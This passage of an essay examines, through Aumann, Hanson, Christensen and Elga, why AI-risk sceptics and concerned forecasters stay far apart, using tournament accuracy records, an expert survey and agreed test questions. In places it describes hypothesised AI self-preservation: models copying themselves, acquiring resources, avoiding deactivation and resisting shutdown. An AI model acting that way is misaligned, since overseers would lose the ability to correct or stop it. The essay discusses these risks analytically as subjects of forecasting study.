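because an average of identical numbers is that same number. By the same reasoning, Owen's prior must give P(catastrophe | M) = b. If they share a prior, a and b must be equal.

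The proof doesn't cover people with different priors. If Nadia had started at 20% and Owen at 0.12%, the two test results would still have cancelled out, but each person would have returned to their own starting point. *The Unilateralist's Curse* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. The AI camps could therefore attribute their disagreement to different priors and accept Aumann's theorem without changing their credences.

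### Hanson on the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people who use this defence must also reckon with what they know about where their priors came from, because their priors should fit their beliefs about those origins. Hanson borrows the example of someone strongly convinced that fleas sing, who learns that the conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to keep the conviction.

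To make this exact, Hanson imagines each person at a point before they had a prior, when they were still unsure which priors they and everyone else would get. The credences they would have had then are their pre-prior. Hanson calls a person pre-rational if, for every claim E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Here qᵢ is the person's pre-prior, pᵢ is their own prior, and p₁ to pₙ are the priors of everyone involved. The person's prior must be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on which priors everyone received. Different people may have different pre-priors.

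Suppose a fair coin decided Nadia's and Owen's priors. Heads gave Nadia 20% and Owen 0.12%, and tails would have swapped them. To be pre-rational, Nadia must think that a catastrophe is 20% likely given heads and 0.12% likely given tails, and Owen must think the reverse. They therefore have to disagree about which result goes with a higher chance of catastrophe. Nadia must also think that heads was 99.4% likely if a catastrophe is coming and only 44.5% likely if one isn't.

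An ordinary coin toss has nothing to do with AI. If Nadia accepts this, she must think a catastrophe is equally likely given heads or tails. Pre-rationality then requires the prior she got from heads to equal the one she would have got from tails. So people who agree that an irrelevant process could just as easily have swapped their priors can be pre-rational only if those priors are the same.

Hanson also proves that, once Nadia knows her own prior, she must regard Owen's as giving her no further information about a catastrophe. Levinstein found a similar condition very hard to accept for Alice, who planned to ignore Bob's credence. On Hanson's account, anyone who keeps a prior that differs from other people's must think that their own prior tracks the truth and that other people's priors do so only as far as they vary with their own prior.

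Ordinary science gives little support to the belief that one was lucky in one's starting point. Hanson considers the possibility that genes make some people more optimistic. Siblings inherit genes by chance, so you wouldn't have been more likely than your sister to get a gene for optimism in a world where optimism was justified. The same applies to culture if children simply copy the adults around them. Some people may extract better information from their surroundings, but Hanson counts that as a difference in evidence rather than in priors.

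### Objections to Hanson's condition

Nobody ever held a pre-prior, and people learn about genetics and upbringing long after they have started forming beliefs. Hanson replies that the condition can include this background knowledge. If B is what you now know about how priors arise, then

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, B) = pᵢ(E | B),

and the same results follow. This answers the worry about timing, but not the question of why your credences should answer to those of an imaginary earlier self. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post, describes the idea as treating the details of one's own creation like an update. The post calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", though it would strongly support common priors if it were.

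Elga's argument about Jill is also an objection to Hanson. Jill's opinion depends on a coin that she knows had no connection with whether God exists, so she can't be pre-rational. If she is still rational, Hanson's condition is too strict. Elga could say that the believer in singing fleas is different, because that conviction presumably conflicts with much else the person believes about fleas, and so violates their own standards.

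The condition may also be too weak. It requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, so Nadia could satisfy it by insisting that her coin really was an omen. People who satisfy it can also still disagree if they have different theories about how their priors arose. They would then be arguing about the origin of their opinions instead of the danger of AI, and each could ask where the other's pre-prior came from. Hanson's argument is strongest against people who already agree about those origins, as Nadia and Owen would if they both thought the coin was ordinary.

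### What each camp would have to believe

Personality is one possible source of the camps' priors. The sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These are only hypotheses. But if inherited differences in personality explain part of the gap, neither camp could defend that part under Hanson's condition, because nobody thinks that the personality people inherit depends on whether AI will be dangerous.

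The influence of colleagues is less clear. A concerned participant would have to ask whether their colleagues would have become just as worried if no catastrophe were coming. If the worry spread because it gave people a sense of purpose, it probably would have spread anyway, so sharing it is no evidence of danger. If it spread because researchers kept finding faults that safe systems wouldn't have, it does depend on whether the danger is real. But the concerned camp can show those faults to the sceptics, so it wouldn't need to appeal to a lucky prior.

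A sceptic would have to ask whether they would have expected slow change just as confidently if a catastrophe were coming. Forecasters might have learned to expect slow change by answering questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is often right. The habit would then be a response to evidence, and useful for such questions. But if it would have worked just as well on those questions in the decades before a catastrophe, the sceptic's success with it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.12% to one of 20%.

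## Evidence that could show which camp is right

If neither camp can assume it had a lucky starting point, each needs another reason to think it judges AI risk better than its opponents. That reason can't come from the arguments they disagree about, because a camp that uses its own disputed credence to decide whom to trust is only repeating the disagreement.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the rule against such reasoning Independence. When people assess an opponent's belief to decide whether to change their own, they should not rely on the reasoning behind their own. Without this rule, a beginner could dismiss a whole field of experts merely because those experts reject something the beginner believes.

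Independence allows people to use facts about how they and their opponents reached their views. Suppose a diner calculates their share of the bill as $43 and checks it several times on paper and with a calculator. A friend who seems to have been just as careful then says $45. Two people that careful would hardly ever disagree, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. The diner can rule out more of these explanations for themselves than for the friend, and so can stay confident in $43. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer, since the diner could have worked it out before seeing the bill. Neither AI camp can reason this way, because no method of forecasting AI catastrophe is reliable enough to make disagreement surprising.

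A long run of disagreements can also be evidence that one side is very unreliable. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. You have excellent evidence that your almanac is a good one, and you compare it with a stranger's. If they disagree about one yes-or-no claim, yours is only about 60% likely to be right. If they disagree about 17 unrelated claims in a row, the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac, and you can trust yours again. The AI camps also disagree about many things, but those disagreements are closely connected, so a long list of them is weaker evidence that one side is very unreliable. Each camp also knows too much about the other to treat it like the stranger in the example.

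Trick questions seem to need an exception. Someone who almost missed the trick in a puzzle has some reason to think that a friend with a different answer did miss it, but this relies on their own reasoning about the puzzle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents other counterexamples and defends a revised principle that avoids them. An exception for tricks would not help much here, because both camps can claim it. Sceptics can say that a vivid story with many steps seems more probable than it is, while concerned participants can argue that people underestimate the chance of sudden change after a long calm period.

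### What remains when the dispute is set aside

Elga worries that, in a wide enough dispute, people who set aside everything they disagree about will have too little left to judge each other by. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about whether abortion is permissible, whether people have souls, and how important rights are in ethics. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she can still treat Beth's other views as reasons to trust her less. If she sets aside her reasoning about all the related questions too, Elga thinks there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she has also set aside her opinion about whether mathematicians are good at ethics.

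The AI camps face a similar problem. A concerned participant could ask how well superforecasters predict elections and wars. But the camps also disagree about whether past patterns are a good guide to an unprecedented technology, so they may disagree about how much this forecasting skill matters.

Christensen suspects that Ann still has some basis for judging Beth's reliability in such cases, since she knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise fades gradually as the dispute widens, rather than disappearing at some point.

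This depends on how people use their independent assessment of an opponent, since Independence alone doesn't require anyone to change their mind. One rule is to compromise unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. Christensen rejects this rule using the example of a man in a foil hat who says Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes so much that you have no independent reason left to think you are the better judge, so the rule would make you doubt nearly everything. Christensen prefers compromising to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as you are and as likely to have reasoned correctly.

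By that standard, each AI camp should give the other's views some weight. They agree that AI will probably outperform people at most cognitive work this century, and each has seen the other follow and restate difficult arguments. Elga also thinks people should give significant weight to each other's views when their disagreement is less deep than Ann and Beth's. The camps have enough in common to compare their forecasting records and knowledge of the subject, and to agree on predictions that might settle part of the dispute.

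### Forecasting records

Anyone can check a forecasting record without first deciding how dangerous AI is. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration came from the 2022 tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had resolved, including some about four AI benchmarks: tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

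| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four outcomes alone favours the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of them.

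The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting fast progress rather than special insight into AI.

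Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone would foresee a sudden break with the past.

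The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100. Because the best short-run forecasters had no distinctive view of the long-run risks, an outsider who wanted to copy them wouldn't know which estimate to choose. The finding doesn't show that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for long-run questions.

These results also come from groups other than the two camps. The organisers chose the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, for their low estimates of AI risk, and recruited the concerned participants separately. The concerned camp's median was 20%, far above the 3% that the tournament's median AI expert gave for extinction. Someone who trusts the tournament's experts more because of their AI forecasts therefore has reason to move from the superforecasters' 0.38% towards 3%, but not to 20%.

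### What pooling adds

In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a large improvement, and the midpoint's guaranteed advantage under the Brier score doesn't show whether pooling would bring one in practice. However, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

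The same method would give the adversarial collaboration a forecast of 2.2%. The median of its 22 final estimates lies halfway between the sceptics' highest estimate, 2%, and the concerned camp's lowest, 2.4%. But this figure depends on the organisers' decision to recruit eleven people for each camp. If they had recruited twice as many concerned participants, the median would have been within the concerned camp's range.

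Pooling works best when people make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. It can't remove a mistake that most of a group shares, such as the superforecasters' low estimate for Olympiad gold. If most sceptics give too much weight to slow change, or most concerned participants give too much weight to long arguments, adding more people from the same camp won't help.

### Knowledge of AI safety

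If one side knows more about the subject, that could also break the tie. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and become hard to control.

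The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% thought we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

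Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the influence could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the vocabulary and take the risks seriously, so they could account for much of the correlation.

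Another difficulty is that only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 experts were well informed and 600 were not, and that half of each group were sceptics and half were concerned. If 5% of the well-informed sceptics and 10% of everyone else replied, a third of the well-informed respondents would be sceptics, compared with half of the other respondents, even though sceptics made up half of both original groups. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

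The survey included a small experiment relevant to the ignorance explanation. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions changed little, and Field found no clear effect of the readings. A short text can't replace knowledge of a field, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read and argued about AI risk for a median of 80 hours and still put the risk at 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI experts are unconcerned, but it is a poor explanation of the gap between these two camps.

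Whether this kind of knowledge passes Christensen's test is also debatable. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers, but this doesn't make them better judges of horoscopes. A sceptic who thinks AI safety theory is mostly speculation could say the same about knowing what instrumental convergence means, and could add that Field's more concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself.

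### Tests chosen in advance

The adversarial collaboration tried to find questions whose answers would bring the camps closer together. Participants forecast the answers to 33 short-term questions and estimated the risk of catastrophe if each answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what the participants' estimates should be if the answer was no.

The most promising question was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation when operating in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

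| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Current credence in catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Credence that the answer will be yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Credence in catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Credence in catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. A no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of yes, so they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5% on average.

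Even this small gain depends on giving weight to both forecasts. Yael can't coherently expect to become less worried, and by Yael's own probabilities the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, so Blake expects Yael to become less worried and the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points. For a pair like this, a test can narrow the expected gap only if the two disagree about its likely result.

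The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. The table compares this question with four others. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| What happens by 2030 | Concerned camp if yes | Concerned camp if no | Sceptical camp if yes | Sceptical camp if no |
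|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
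| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The camps worry about different things, which is part of the difficulty. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would advance and whether AI would seek power. People can also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI resists being shut down, a concerned participant may picture a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture one that meets the definition on a technicality. One sceptic objected that a model might pass METR's test "only barely", and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. One concerned participant would be slightly reassured by a yes, because it would show that the evaluations work.

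The researchers suggest that the years before 2030 may provide too little information about the rest of the century, or that better questions exist. They also didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once. Five tests that each closed 5% of the gap could close more together, but not if they all measured the same underlying development.

### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

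The most informative question for each camp was whether people its members already trusted would change their minds, because that could be a sign of surprising new evidence. A concerned participant may not know what discovery would make AI safe, but can still expect good alignment researchers to recognise it. By 2030, those researchers will also have seen far more evidence than any single test could provide.

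This pattern fits Elga's account of disagreement. In disputes over many linked questions, people tend to count as peers those who already agree with them about most of the questions. Elga denies that this amounts to ignoring everyone else, since people should still listen to opposing arguments. But it does mean that a change of mind on one side may have little effect on the other.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about alignment researchers would, in expectation, widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic with a credence close to zero, would not move in either case and thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Combining their forecasts of the answer in the same way as for Blake and Yael gives an expected gap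 of about 33 points, up from 30.

Superforecasters come closer to being judges both camps accept, since the concerned camp would also adjust its credences if superforecasters changed their minds. But they are hardly neutral, because most of the sceptics are superforecasters.

### Developments since 2023

The question about dangerous capabilities stays open until the end of 2030, and it had no known ruling by December 2026. A Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026 found that some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous threshold. Withholding a model doesn't settle the question, though, because an evaluator must conclude that a model has all three abilities.

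No known follow-up has collected new estimates from the 22 participants either. The closest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has different members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

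Forecasters can expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting a catastrophe. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Superforecasters gave a 70% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, while experts gave it 62%. A sceptic could accept all these forecasts and stay at 0.12%, because in 2023 the sceptics already expected very capable AI and did not think it would end civilisation by 2100.

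More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one.

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a camp's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right. The camps would find it easier to agree on this before 2030, while neither knows which answer would favour its side.
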